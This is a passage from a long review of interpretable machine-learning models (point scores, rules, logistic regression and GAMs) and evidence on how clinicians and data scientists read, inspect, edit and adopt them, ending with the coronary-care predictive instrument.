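In this version, the weight of 1.61 becomes 1.61 / 5.2, or 0.31, so an extra unit raises a person's risk by 31 percentage points as long as the risk stays between 0 and 1.

Most people could tell whether an output would rise or fall, because they needed only the sign of the weight. On this question, the straight-line model had a small advantage over the logistic model, between 3 and 16 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval). The advantage was between 23 and 50 points when people had to choose the size of the change from four options. With the logistic model, they most often answered "don't know", and next most often chose a wrong size. Yet most participants said neither model was easier to use, so asking staff which form they prefer might not have revealed the difference.

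The survey exaggerates the problem in one respect, because participants did not know what kind of model either set of coefficients came from, and a straight line is the natural guess. A statistician with a calculator who knew that the model was logistic could have worked out the right answer. The survey is better evidence of how people read a list of weights given without instructions. Even specialists seem to read it as if the weights added to the risk.

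Straightening the model reduced the area under the curve by no more than about 0.003 on public datasets about credit and bankruptcy. But it turns every risk below about 7 per cent into 0 and every risk above about 93 per cent into 1. For some models of one lending dataset, about 80 per cent of predictions became 0 or 1. A lender that only ranks applicants near the middle may accept this, but an emergency department that wants to know whether a patient's risk is 0.5 per cent or 5 per cent cannot, because both become 0.

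Point scores are another option. A developer can fit a logistic regression, round its weights to whole points and print a table of the risk for each total. Suppose a total of 0 means a risk of 5 per cent and each point multiplies the odds by 3. The totals from 0 to 4 then correspond to risks of 5, 14, 32, 59 and 81 per cent. A doctor adds up the points and looks up the risk. The table also shows that the third point raises the risk more than the first. If the model is used only for a yes-or-no decision, the doctor doesn't need the table, because a fixed cut-off on the risk corresponds to a fixed cut-off on the total.

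GAMs that predict a probability are hard to read for the same reason as logistic regression. The height of each curve is normally in log-odds, so the same rise in a curve adds different amounts to different patients' risks. The reader must also find the right height on every plot and add them up. Dervovic and colleagues tested people only on two-factor linear models and left GAM curves to later work. Abdul and others had earlier measured the mental effort of using sparse linear models and GAMs, but Dervovic and colleagues point out that those models predicted quantities, not probabilities, so people did not have to interpret log-odds. Evidence that people can read a GAM's plots when it predicts a quantity, such as a price, would not show that they can read a GAM of medical risk.

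### Learning the weights well enough to manipulate the output

People can learn something useful from a long list of weights without calculating anything. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2022) gave online participants models that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. One was a linear model that gives each word a weight and adds up the weights, ignoring word order. Participants practised on some reviews and were then tested on editing new ones to lower the model's confidence in its original answer. Those who had seen the weights during practice lowered it more than those who had not, although nobody saw weights during the test.

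Participants also tried to predict the model's answers on new reviews, but the benefits highlighted in the paper's abstract are all for editing. A person can edit a review by swapping a few words they know have large weights, but predicting the answer for a whole review requires balancing all its words, including those whose weights they have forgotten. Testing only whether people can predict a linear model's answers could therefore miss what they have learned from it, and success at editing doesn't prove that they could predict its answers.

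The experiment also included a neural network called BERT. Highlighting the words that mattered in each review, a popular kind of post hoc explanation, did not help people manipulate BERT. Showing them the weights from a linear model trained to imitate BERT did help, probably because the same weights apply to every review, so people can use what they learn from one review on the next. This may also explain why participants in the wine experiment could manage without the weights on the screen.

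Knowing which factors raise a score helps a nurse check it, but a loan applicant or a hotel that buys fake reviews can use the same knowledge to get around the model. Whoever deploys a linear model should therefore decide who needs to see its weights and, separately, whether the people it scores could change the factors without changing what those factors are supposed to measure.

### One model shown as a score and as a rule

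Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman, in *What do we even know about interpretability?* (2024), tested whether a model's form changes the decisions people make with it, which none of the experiments above shows. They gave people the same model in two forms, so any difference in behaviour must come from the form. One was a point score, and the other was a rule in disjunctive normal form, which joins groups of conditions with "or", as in "A, or both B and C".

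People relied on the score more than on the rule, and they made more serious errors when using the score. When the team replaced the score's whole numbers with non-integer weights, people behaved much as they did with the rule.

People may have followed the whole-number score because whole numbers made the model look simple, and they were readier to accept a calculation that looked simple. Another possible explanation is that they took the total as a measure of confidence, which a rule does not provide. This is less likely, because the version with non-integer weights also has a total, and people did not treat it like the whole-number score. The experiment does not show whether the awkward numbers made people think harder about the case or put them off the model. Either could reduce reliance, but only thinking harder would help them tell which outputs to reject.

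In a companion paper, *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024) compared decisions people made with a black box and with interpretable models. They accounted for people's prior beliefs and measured reliance against a standard of rational behaviour. Interpretable models could lead to overreliance, and its extent varied between models that researchers would consider equally interpretable. The paper concludes that transparency is currently "counterproductive" for getting people to rely on models appropriately.

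Following a model's advice can be reasonable for one person and overreliant for another, depending on what each believed beforehand. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 30 per cent chance of needing a specialist. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time, both for patients who need one and for those who don't, recommends calling one. Bayes's rule, a standard formula for updating beliefs, multiplies the doctor's initial odds of 0.3/0.7 by 0.8/0.2, giving odds of 1.71, or a probability of 63 per cent. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the doctor should call the specialist. A colleague who began at 10 per cent would reach only 31 per cent, and would be relying on the model too much by calling.

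This calculation treats the model's output as new evidence. If the doctor's first estimate already took account of the same factors, the output should change that estimate less. A readable model has an advantage here because the doctor can see which factors it has counted. But the doctor may also find a familiar list of factors convincing and count the same evidence twice.

The abstracts of the two papers give no sample sizes, effect sizes or task details, and the companion paper's abstract does not define its rational standard. A hospital therefore cannot use the findings to estimate how many extra errors a point score would cause. The findings are still a good reason to test the form of a model before deployment, but they do not show that non-integer weights are a safeguard, since people who follow a model less may also reject more of its good advice.

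### What speaks for each form

A point score suits decisions in which many factors each contribute a little and the user needs a level of risk. The user only has to add points, and a printed table can replace the log-odds calculation. The total alone doesn't show which factors produced it, which makes the score harder to check. Two patients with 5 points may have no factor in common, so the card or screen should show the points for each factor next to the total. If the results of Skirzynski and colleagues hold up, people may also follow a score too readily because it is easy to use.

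Rules are better when a few conditions determine the recommendation. A doctor can see which condition triggered it and therefore which entry to verify before acting. Rules with numerical cut-offs should stay on display, because people forget the numbers. The order of a rule list may slow the reader, but it guarantees a single answer. In an unordered set, two rules that apply can contradict each other, so the developer must specify which takes precedence.

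A linear formula with visible weights is a good way to show which factors matter and in which direction. People seem to remember this without the formula in front of them, which may be enough for them to notice when an output moves the wrong way. The formula is poorly suited to working out exact risks by hand. If the weights are in log-odds, the screen should show the change in risk for the individual patient so that users don't have to convert the weights themselves.

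GAMs have the advantage when a factor's effect changes direction, as when both very low and very high blood pressure are dangerous. A single weight cannot represent that, and a score or rule can do so only by splitting the factor into ranges. The drawback is that readers get a set of plots, which someone at a desk can study but a nurse at a bedside probably cannot combine.

These recommendations rest on studies of people unlike most of the intended users. Lage and colleagues, Rawshan and colleagues and Arora and colleagues recruited their main samples online, and Dervovic and colleagues surveyed a bank's AI staff. A hospital can get more relevant evidence by writing its model in two forms and testing each on a different group of its own nurses or doctors, using the same cases. If staff will use the model from memory, they should take the test without the card. The test should also include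 cases in which the model is wrong, because people may be least likely to question the form they read fastest.

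## Having experts inspect the model before deployment

Unlike a nurse at the bedside, the people who approve the A-B-C score can spend an afternoon examining it with the training data, and can change the points before the score affects anyone. Some advocates of transparent models argue that most checking should happen before deployment. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) point out that clinicians often have no time to verify an explanation for every patient. They argue that experts can validate a whole transparent model once, and staff can then use its predictions without verifying each one.

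If they are right, it matters less that people struggle to read a formula at the bedside, provided that the inspectors find the faults.

### The pneumonia model that made asthma look safe

The best-known success comes from a mid-1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. The team also tried a method that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read the rules, and one of the rules it learned was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

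The rule described the data correctly. Hospitals considered asthmatic patients with pneumonia to be at high risk and usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the modellers noticed the rule and asked the project's doctors about it at the next meeting. Anyone could have questioned the rule, but the doctors needed their medical knowledge to work out the likely reason for it.

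The team then decided to use logistic regression on patients instead of the neural networks. Its members could have fixed the networks' asthma problem, for instance by retraining them without that factor. But the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see, such as a lower risk for pregnant women if they too had received aggressive treatment. The logistic regression model had also given asthma a negative weight, but anyone could see the weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

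Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM on 14,199 patients from the same project, adding terms for some pairs of factors, shown as heat maps. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and the team proposed deleting or redrawing that term. The plots also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the 1990s project had not recognised as problems. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, but left this for further investigation.

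This case shows that inspection can find a dangerous pattern, but it doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many such patterns the data contained. If lung disease and chest pain are faults of the same kind, the 1990s team found at most one in three. In his slides *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) asks what other bad patterns the rule learner had missed. Asthma was also an easy fault to spot, since it was a single yes-or-no factor with an effect whose direction even a layperson would question. Moreover, a team that overlooks a fault can't publish an account of it.

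### How many planted faults data scientists find

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied what inspectors notice. They planted common problems in census data on people's incomes and watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model trained on the data. Six had a GAM with its plots, and five had a black box with SHAP explanations.

| Problem | Participants who noticed |
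|---|---|
| Age replaced by 38, the average, for a tenth of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer entered under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included as two separate factors | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Model trained on 1994 data, proposed for use today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few misclassified cases to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

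Kaur and colleagues report that each person found an average of 2.5 problems. But an experienced data scientist could have answered the last two questions without studying the plots. Participants found the four problems in the data itself 11 times out of a possible 44, or 25 per cent. The scoring was also generous, because each problem had its own question directing participants to the relevant factor, and any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing the problem.

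The participants still rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. The false ages had produced a spike in predicted income at age 38. One GAM user noticed the spike but took it for a real pattern, writing, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Those who saw a GAM correctly answered more factual questions about the plots than those who saw SHAP, and found the work less demanding. But few people in either group understood what they were reading. Only 1.9 per cent could accurately explain the score axis on the single-factor plots, and 47.6 per cent did not understand it at all. Some participants saw displays with the factor names rearranged so that the least important factors appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model,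 especially if they used the GAM, but were no more likely to voice suspicion. About two-thirds of all survey participants rated the model as ready to deploy.

Most of the 11 data scientists were new to the census data, and developers who have worked with a dataset for months may do better. In the survey, people who had used machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. But Kaur and colleagues planted problems that working data scientists had described in interviews as common in their own jobs.

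A later experiment suggests that such displays can even make inspection worse. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, asked 119 practitioners questions about a dataset and a model. Those given static plots, from either a GAM or SHAP, spent a fifth as much time on the task as a control group without interpretability tools, and their answers were 17 per cent less accurate. Interactive tools did not solve the problem. Kaur and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to stop looking once they have an answer that seems good enough. People probably reach such an answer sooner with a plot than with raw data.

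### Doctors can read the curves but disagree about which to keep

Data scientists may miss medical faults in a model because they know little medicine. Hegselmann and colleagues therefore tested 12 doctors at University Hospital Münster in Germany on a GAM that predicted deaths in intensive care. After a ten-minute video, each doctor examined eight plots, four of which the researchers had chosen because they contradicted medical knowledge.

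The doctors correctly judged 83 per cent of true-or-false statements about the plots, such as that a breathing rate of 35 carried a lower risk than a rate of 30. Guessing would have given 50 per cent. If the doctors guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew about two-thirds of the answers. They typically described themselves as "certain" that they understood.

They also had to say whether they would keep each plot in the model. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

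alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The doctors' alpha was 0.01, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It would have been 1 if they had all rejected only the four plots that contradicted medical knowledge. Hegselmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different standards. Some doctors kept most plots and intended to treat the model's output with caution, while others kept only those that matched what they knew. If a hospital asks one doctor to approve a model, the result will therefore depend heavily on which doctor it asks.

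### A four-hour inspection of a readmission model

Some of the same researchers later inspected a model of their own. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) used records of 15,589 stays in intensive care to predict which patients would return or die within three days of discharge. Their GAM had 80 single-factor curves and five terms for pairs of factors. Two senior physicians and the model's developer went through all 85 together in four hours, or about three minutes per curve or term.

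Nobody had planted faults or listed them beforehand. The inspectors marked 33 of the 85 terms as problematic and removed 18. Their best find, from histograms of the data, was that the hospital had changed how it measured a blood-clotting test, so the five curves based on that test would not apply to future patients. The problem had not come up before the inspection. As with asthma, the inspectors needed both the plots and knowledge of how the hospital worked.

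The inspectors removed ten terms, including all five pairs, at least partly because they could not interpret them. They kept other curves with known problems, because most curves had some oddity and they had no clear rule for when to delete one. The curve for age, one of the most important in the final model, has a peak at 60 that nobody could explain. The inspectors also reported that they tended to invent explanations without clear evidence and to defer to the algorithm when a curve was hard to understand, which would weaken any review.

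The paper credits the inspection with improving predictions on held-out patients. Whether it did depends on which version of the model one compares:

| Version of the model | Terms | Area under the precision-recall curve | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single factors only | 80 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| With five pairs added | 85 | 0.113 | 0.646 |
| After inspection | 67 | 0.119 | 0.680 |

The precision-recall measure reflects how many of the model's alarms are correct, and random guessing would score about 0.06 here. The inspected model did better than the 85-term version, but adding the pairs had made the model worse, and an automatic test on held-out data would have been enough to reject them. The doctors' judgement mattered more for the 13 single-factor curves they deleted. Compared with the 80-curve model, deleting these curves barely changed the AUC and lowered the precision-recall score from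 0.130 to 0.119. This drop is smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.02, so it may be noise, but the figures don't show that the deletions improved predictions.

Hegselmann and colleagues also built the model for an American hospital's patients, but they retrained it on those patients' data and did not compare versions with and without the deleted curves, so this tested the choice of factors but not the inspectors' edits.

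### Redrawing a curve by hand

Deleting a whole curve is a crude fix when only part of it is wrong. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer, a free tool that lets an expert select part of a curve on screen and drag it, flatten it or make it rise steadily. After each edit, the tool recalculates the model's accuracy. It also lists the patients' characteristics so that the expert can see which groups the edit affects, and keeps a log of changes so that the expert can undo them.

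A physician on the team used it to edit a model that predicted which children would need treatment for sepsis. The faults were not known in advance. The physician removed a peak in predicted risk at a body temperature of 96°F, since there is no physiological reason for 96°F to be more dangerous than 95°F. Predicted risk also dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip so that the model would not make feverish children look healthier than they were.

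The team also returned to the pneumonia data, where it already knew about the asthma problem. It set the effect of asthma to zero and raised the risk for patients over 100. The original curve had made their risk about the same as for people 30 years younger. The age change affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool and produced two new false alarms, lowering accuracy by 0.0004.

Those 5,000 patients came from the training data, so the figure doesn't show how the edited model would perform on new patients. Wang and colleagues didn't test any of the edits on new data, though they planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor it there. They regard accuracy on existing data as secondary, because editing is meant to make a model safer. This is reasonable, but it makes the safety of the edits depend on the physician's judgement.

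Seven data scientists who tried the tool on a model of loan repayment all gave it the top rating for enjoyment, but they agreed less about what to edit. The model rated applicants with almost no debt as less likely to repay than those with slightly more, and the researchers suggested raising the curve at the low-debt end. Five of the seven thought the original pattern made sense, because people without debts may have little experience of repaying loans. Two of those five raised the curve anyway. One wanted a curve that moved in a single direction, and the other did not want to punish people for having no debt. A third participant was uncomfortable with the change and would have asked a finance expert first.

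### When a surprising pattern is true

The two who raised the curve removed a pattern they believed was real. A lender may have good reason to do that, since American lenders must explain refusals to applicants and a strange curve is hard to defend. But an expert can also delete a real pattern by mistake because it is unfamiliar.

Suppose 8 of a model's 80 curves are faulty, and inspectors remove half of the faulty curves and one in eight of the sound ones. They delete 4 faulty curves and 9 sound ones, so most of the deletions are mistakes. Inspectors who are fairly good at recognising sound curves can still remove more sound curves than faulty ones, because there are many more sound ones to misjudge.

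Plausibility is a poor test of whether a curve is true. One participant in the survey by Kaur and colleagues justified the model's higher prediction for widowed people by suggesting that they inherit assets. People can find a story like this for almost any curve, including one produced by a data error. Conversely, a correct curve may look wrong because nobody reviewing it knows the explanation. The physician who edited the sepsis model found that the risk was lowest when children breathed about five times a minute less than the official norm. This looked like an error, and a less knowledgeable editor might have changed it, but the physician kept it because healthy adults also breathe more slowly than the official range suggests.

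Even a real pattern in the data may need to be removed, depending on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unedited pneumonia model is right for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under the care patients actually receive. But it needs repair before a doctor uses it to decide who gets that care. Inspectors therefore need to know which decision the model will inform before they can judge whether a curve is faulty.

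Testing on held-out patients can settle some of these cases. If a curve reflects an outdated way of measuring blood clotting, a model without that curve should do better on patients measured in the new way. Asthma is different, because the held-out asthmatic patients also received intensive care. Removing the asthma effect may make predictions for them less accurate even though it makes the model safer for deciding admissions. To test the edit directly, a hospital would have to withhold intensive care from some asthmatic patients, which would be unethical, so the case for the edit must rest on medical evidence from outside the dataset.

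### Faults that are hard to see in the plots

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found that different training algorithms can produce equally accurate GAMs with contradictory curves. An inspector who sees only one model may therefore be reassured by curves that reflect the algorithm more than the patients. GAMs that use very few factors are the quickest to inspect, but they can miss patterns in the data and treat rare groups unfairly.

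Related factors also make a model harder to inspect. The model that the 12 doctors examined had curves for a patient's total score on a scale of consciousness and for the separate parts of that score. An inspector must add these curves together to see how the model treats a drowsy patient, and each curve may look harmless alone. Related factors can also undo a repair. If a developer deletes asthma from the data and retrains the pneumonia model, wheezing or chronic lung disease may take over some of asthma's apparent protective effect. Setting the asthma term to zero without retraining avoids this, but the inspectors should still examine the related terms.

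### What developers gain from transparency

The studies support part of the advocates' reply. Readable models let developers and doctors find the asthma and blood-clotting problems, which a good accuracy score would not have revealed. But when Kaur and colleagues planted faults, data scientists missed most of them, and the doctors in Münster could not agree on which curves to reject. This evidence is too weak to justify telling staff that they no longer need to check individual predictions. Even a perfect inspection before deployment could not catch later input errors, such as a mistyped age.

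Developers also value transparency for reasons other than finding faults. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), practitioners said they used it to build trust between teams as well as to debug models, and one said other teams accepted a model's limitations more easily as a result. Some participants in the 2020 survey said they would use the plots to persuade a customer that the model was ready. A hospital should therefore ask a supplier which faults an inspection found and what changed, since clear plots may only be part of the sales pitch.

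### Estimating what the inspectors missed

A hospital can measure how well its inspectors catch faults by planting some, as Kaur and colleagues did. Before the review, someone outside the inspection team alters a few of the model's curves, for example by reversing a factor's effect or adding a false dip. The share of planted faults that the inspectors find is their detection rate for that kind of fault. The same person restores the curves after the review.

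To estimate how many faults remain when nobody planted them, two teams can inspect the model separately and compare lists. Suppose one team finds 10 genuine faults, the other finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, or 40 per cent. If it also found 40 per cent of all the faults, the total is 8 / 0.4 = 20. The teams have found 14 different faults between them, so about 6 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to notice the same obvious faults, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

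The hospital should also keep the unedited model and run both versions on later patients without showing either output to staff. Before this comparison, the inspectors should write down how they expect each edit to affect accuracy, so that they can't explain away the result. They might expect an edit to improve accuracy, as with the blood-clotting curves, or to reduce it for the sake of safety, as with asthma.

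## Getting clinicians to use a score

Even a score that has passed inspection helps patients only if doctors use it. One well-documented case is the acute ischemic heart disease predictive instrument, an American score from the early 1980s. It estimates the chance that a patient's symptoms come from acute cardiac ischemia, meaning either a heart attack or unstable angina (a shortage of blood to the heart that may lead to a heart attack). Its developers wanted to keep patients without acute ischemia out of coronary care units, where beds are scarce. More than half of the people American hospitals admitted with chest pain turned out not to have acute ischemia, according to Hagen's *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units* (1997).

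The instrument is a logistic regression with seven yes-or-no factors, and *Differences in Management of Suspected Myocardial Infarction in Men and Women* (Green and Ruffin, 1993) lists them all. Four come from the patient's account: pain or pressure in the chest or left arm, whether that is the main complaint, an earlier heart attack, and past use of nitroglycerin for angina. The other three come from the electrocardiogram (ECG): a flattened ST segment, an ST segment raised or lowered by at least 1 mm, and a T wave that is unusually tall or upside down. The ST segment and the T wave are the parts of the trace that follow the main spike of each heartbeat.

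A printed table spares doctors the log-odds calculation. Green and Mehr (1997), in *What Alters Physicians' Decisions to Admit to the Coronary Care Unit?*, put one on a pocket card with 54 figures, ranging from 4 to 90 per cent. This part of it is for patients whose main complaint is chest pain:

| Earlier heart attack or nitroglycerin use | Normal ST and T | ST flattened | ST raised or lowered | ST raised or lowered, and T abnormal |
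|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 19% | 35% | 54% | 78% |
| One of them | 27% | 46% | 64% | 85% |
| Both | 37% | 58% | 75% | 90% |

### When someone else does the arithmetic

In 1984 Pozen, D'Agostino and colleagues published a trial at several hospitals that compared periods with and without the instrument. With it, coronary-care admissions among patients who did not have ischemia fell by 30 per cent. The developers expected general use to prevent 250,000 unnecessary admissions a year. But Corey and Merenstein (1987) explain in *Applying the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument* that in the original studies a research assistant worked out each probability on a programmable calculator and gave it to the doctor. The trial therefore tested whether doctors respond to the probability when they are given it, but not whether they would seek it out.

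A later experiment, reported in *How did the acute ischemic heart disease predictive instrument reduce unnecessary coronary care unit admissions?* (1988), suggests why the number changed decisions. In it, 86 physicians estimated the risk for three written cases. Their average estimate for the low-risk case was 46 per cent, compared with the instrument's 19 per cent. For the other two cases, their averages were within four percentage points of the instrument's figures. They considered keeping a patient out of coronary care only when their own estimate was between about 10 and 30 per cent. The instrument probably worked by lowering estimates that were too high into that range.

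Some doctors worried that the instrument would instead lead them to send home patients with heart attacks. *Predictive Instrument to Improve Coronary-Care-Unit Admission Practices* (1984), a letter from an emergency physician, pointed out that the trial's rate of missed diagnoses was 2.5 per cent without the instrument and 3.3 per cent with it. The difference may have been due to chance, but a doctor has more to fear from sending home a patient with a heart attack than from admitting one unnecessarily.

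### Two uses among 71 patients

Corey and Merenstein tried the instrument at a 250-bed community hospital in Pittsburgh, where the doctors had to work out the probability themselves. In the first phase, doctors or nurses could enrol any eligible patient who gave written consent. The doctor then opened an envelope containing a worksheet. Half the worksheets included a table for finding the probability, and the rest were for the control group and had no table. Staff enrolled 58 of 462 eligible patients, or 12.6 per cent.

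In the second phase, Corey and Merenstein dropped the consent forms and the randomisation, which they thought had been a nuisance to busy staff. They left worksheets in a dispenser and told doctors to use them as they saw fit. Each worksheet took 30 to 60 seconds to complete. Doctors used the instrument for two of the next 71 eligible patients (2.8 per cent).

Use of the score itself may have fallen less than these percentages suggest. Half the first-phase worksheets had no table, so doctors could see a score for only about 29 patients, or 6 per cent of those eligible. Two uses in 71 are also compatible with a true rate from 0.3 to 10 per cent. The figures are better evidence of low uptake throughout than of a sharp fall when the trial ended.

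Corey and Merenstein then interviewed the six doctors who had used the instrument most. All six said it gave them no new information, and none wanted to keep using it. Only one said the time it took was a problem. The interviews did not include doctors who had never picked up a worksheet, who might have complained more about time.

The six may have been wrong to think they learned nothing new from the score, since the 86 physicians in the later experiment badly overestimated the risk in the low-risk case. But the Pittsburgh results gave them little reason to change their minds. Among only 16 patients in the hospital's intermediate care unit, which took less serious cases, 71 per cent of ischemia diagnoses proved false without the score and none did with it. Among 22 patients in the coronary care unit, 18 per cent proved false without the score and 45 per cent with it, a difference that could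 easily be chance. Corey and Merenstein concluded that they could not claim an overall benefit.

They also calculated that the 30 per cent reduction in the 1984 trial meant a different decision for one chest-pain patient in 16. At 30 to 60 seconds per worksheet, each changed decision would take 8 to 16 minutes of a doctor's time. That is little time to spend for a coronary-care bed, but a doctor who judges the score from memory will mostly remember worksheets that made no difference.

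### A correct objection that ended the score's use

More than one doctor criticised particular factors without being asked. Their example was old right bundle branch block, a long-standing fault in the heart's electrical wiring that can alter the same parts of the ECG as a heart attack. A patient with this condition could get the same probability as one whose ECG showed a heart attack in progress. Corey and Merenstein report that once doctors had seen such an obvious error, they trusted the score less for later patients.

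The doctors noticed that an output was wrong and, because they had entered the ECG findings themselves, could tell which findings had produced it. This is what advocates of transparent models hope for. A doctor might also have noticed an absurd output from a black box, but the visible factors made it possible to see why the output was wrong and which other patients the fault would affect.

But when doctors noticed the fault, they abandoned the score instead of correcting it. Suppose 5 patients in 100 have an old block. At a rate of one changed decision per 16 patients, a doctor who used the score only for the other 95 would still change about six decisions, while a doctor who threw the worksheets away would change none. In a commentary printed with the study, Gehlbach asks whether a possible error in the scale justifies rejecting the whole instrument, since no diagnostic method is free of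 error.

The doctors' reaction is easier to defend if the fault is evidence of how careful the developers were. A doctor who sees that a score confuses an old bundle branch block with a heart attack may wonder what else the developers overlooked, and the calibration figures that could help the doctor check are in a journal, not on the worksheet. Corey and Merenstein recommended changing the factors that doctors found disturbing. A simpler step is to print the known exceptions. Green and Mehr printed a warning on the back of their card that some patients, especially diabetics, can have ischemia with few or none of the listed signs, but they did not mention bundle branch block.

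Gehlbach also offers explanations that are less flattering to doctors. Doctors would rather admit too many patients than miss a heart attack, and following most such instruments would mean doing less. Doctors also overrate their intuition, and they may accept a better scanner more readily than a formula that outperforms their own judgment. These explanations are plausible, but Gehlbach did not test them, and they do not explain why the doctors singled out a real fault.

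### Learning the factors without using the card

Corey and Merenstein counted worksheets, so they would have missed any influence the instrument had on doctors who learned from it without filling one out. Green and Mehr found what looked like such an influence when their own trial failed.

At a 100-bed rural hospital in Michigan, residents (doctors in training) decided whether patients with suspected ischemia should go to coronary care or to an ordinary bed with a heart monitor. In November 1987 Green gave a talk that described the instrument and showed how heavily the residents had been using coronary care. The evidence came from records that Green and Smith reviewed in *Evaluation of Two Acute Cardiac Ischemia Decision-Support Tools* (1988). The trial began in July 1988. For a year, residents received the pocket cards one week and gave them back the next.

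| Period | Patients | Placed in coronary care |
|---|---|---|
| January 1984 to September 1985 | 108 | 90% |
| January to June 1988, after the talk | 50 | 56% |
| July 1988 to June 1989, weeks with cards | 30 | 57% |
| July 1988 to June 1989, weeks without cards | 59 | 53% |
| July to December 1989, after the trial | 45 | 64% |

Having the cards made no detectable difference to whether patients went to coronary care. The odds ratio comparing admission there with and without the cards was 1.046 after adjustment for patients' risk and other characteristics, where 1 means no difference. The odds had already fallen sharply, from almost 9 to 1 in the first period (97 patients to coronary care and 11 to ordinary beds) to 1.3 to 1 in early 1988 (28 and 22). After adjustment, the odds in 1988 were 0.165 times those in the first period.

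Green and Mehr suggest that the residents had learned from the talk which findings to look for. The instrument's developers had chosen its seven factors from 57 candidates, and doctors often pay attention to signs that predict little. In interviews months after the project, residents could accurately list the factors but could not remember the probabilities on the card. The students in the wine and mushroom experiment also remembered the gist of a model but not its exact numbers.

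Clinicians may only need to know the factors. Green and Mehr tested a tally that sends a patient to coronary care if more than two of the seven factors are present. Chest pain as the main complaint counts as two, so one more factor is enough. The tally treats an earlier heart attack and a raised ST segment alike, although the card gives these two patients risks of 27 and 54 per cent. Even so, the tally and the residents' own decisions both predicted heart attacks about as well as the full instrument did.

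### How far the Michigan figures can be trusted

The talk may not have caused the drop. Green and Mehr have no figures for the 27 months between September 1985 and January 1988, and the talk came near the end of that gap. Coronary-care use could have fallen a year or more before anyone described the instrument. The residents had also changed during the gap. After the talk, colleagues questioned unnecessary coronary-care admissions at departmental conferences, so the residents may have responded to that criticism without learning the factors.

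Green and Mehr give some evidence against a general trend. The hospital's policy did not change, patients' scores were similar in every period, and private doctors at the same hospital kept sending patients to coronary care at about the same rate as before. The private doctors are a useful comparison, but they differed from the residents in other ways besides missing the talk.

The evidence that the cards made no difference is also weak. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.36 to 3.0. If residents without cards send 53 per cent of patients to coronary care, residents with cards could be sending anywhere from about 29 to 77 per cent. Green and Mehr also don't report how often residents looked at the cards. Green and Ruffin, who studied the same service in the same year, describe the score as unknown to the physicians at admission, though residents had the cards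 every other week.

Green and Mehr call the residents' use of coronary care optimal, meaning that it matched the best possible result from using the instrument. In the trial year the residents sent 13 of 15 patients with heart attacks to coronary care, but also 35 of 74 without. Green and Ruffin found that the residents sent 29 of 43 men to coronary care but only 22 of 50 women, although the two groups had almost the same average score and eight heart attacks each. Adjusted for age and score, the odds for women were 0.362 times those for men. Green and Ruffin think this may reflect unnecessary treatment of men rather than neglect of women. The patient's sex is not one of the instrument's seven factors, so a resident who looked up a man and a woman with the same findings would have read the same risk for both.

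A hospital that relies on doctors to remember a score cannot be sure what they are applying. Reprinting the card is also not enough to update the score, because doctors who learned the old factors will keep using them. If the aim is only to draw attention to a few neglected signs, a talk may do more than a calculator, and the model may have influenced doctors even if few are recorded as using it.

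### Putting the number in front of the doctor

Hagen credits the change in Michigan to teaching in small groups with regular feedback afterwards. Information without such contact has had less effect. Lee, Pearson and Johnson (1995) tested whether risk information alone would change the treatment of patients with chest pain. The hospital admitted 52 per cent of patients during the intervention and 51 per cent in the control periods, and sent 10 per cent to coronary care in both.

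At another university hospital, researchers attached a chest-pain rule to the back of forms that doctors already filled in. Doctors reported looking at the rule for 115 of 252 patients (46 per cent), far more often than the Pittsburgh doctors used a worksheet, but they said it had changed only one decision. Senior doctors used it least. The most common reasons for disregarding it were doctors' confidence in their own judgement and lack of time.

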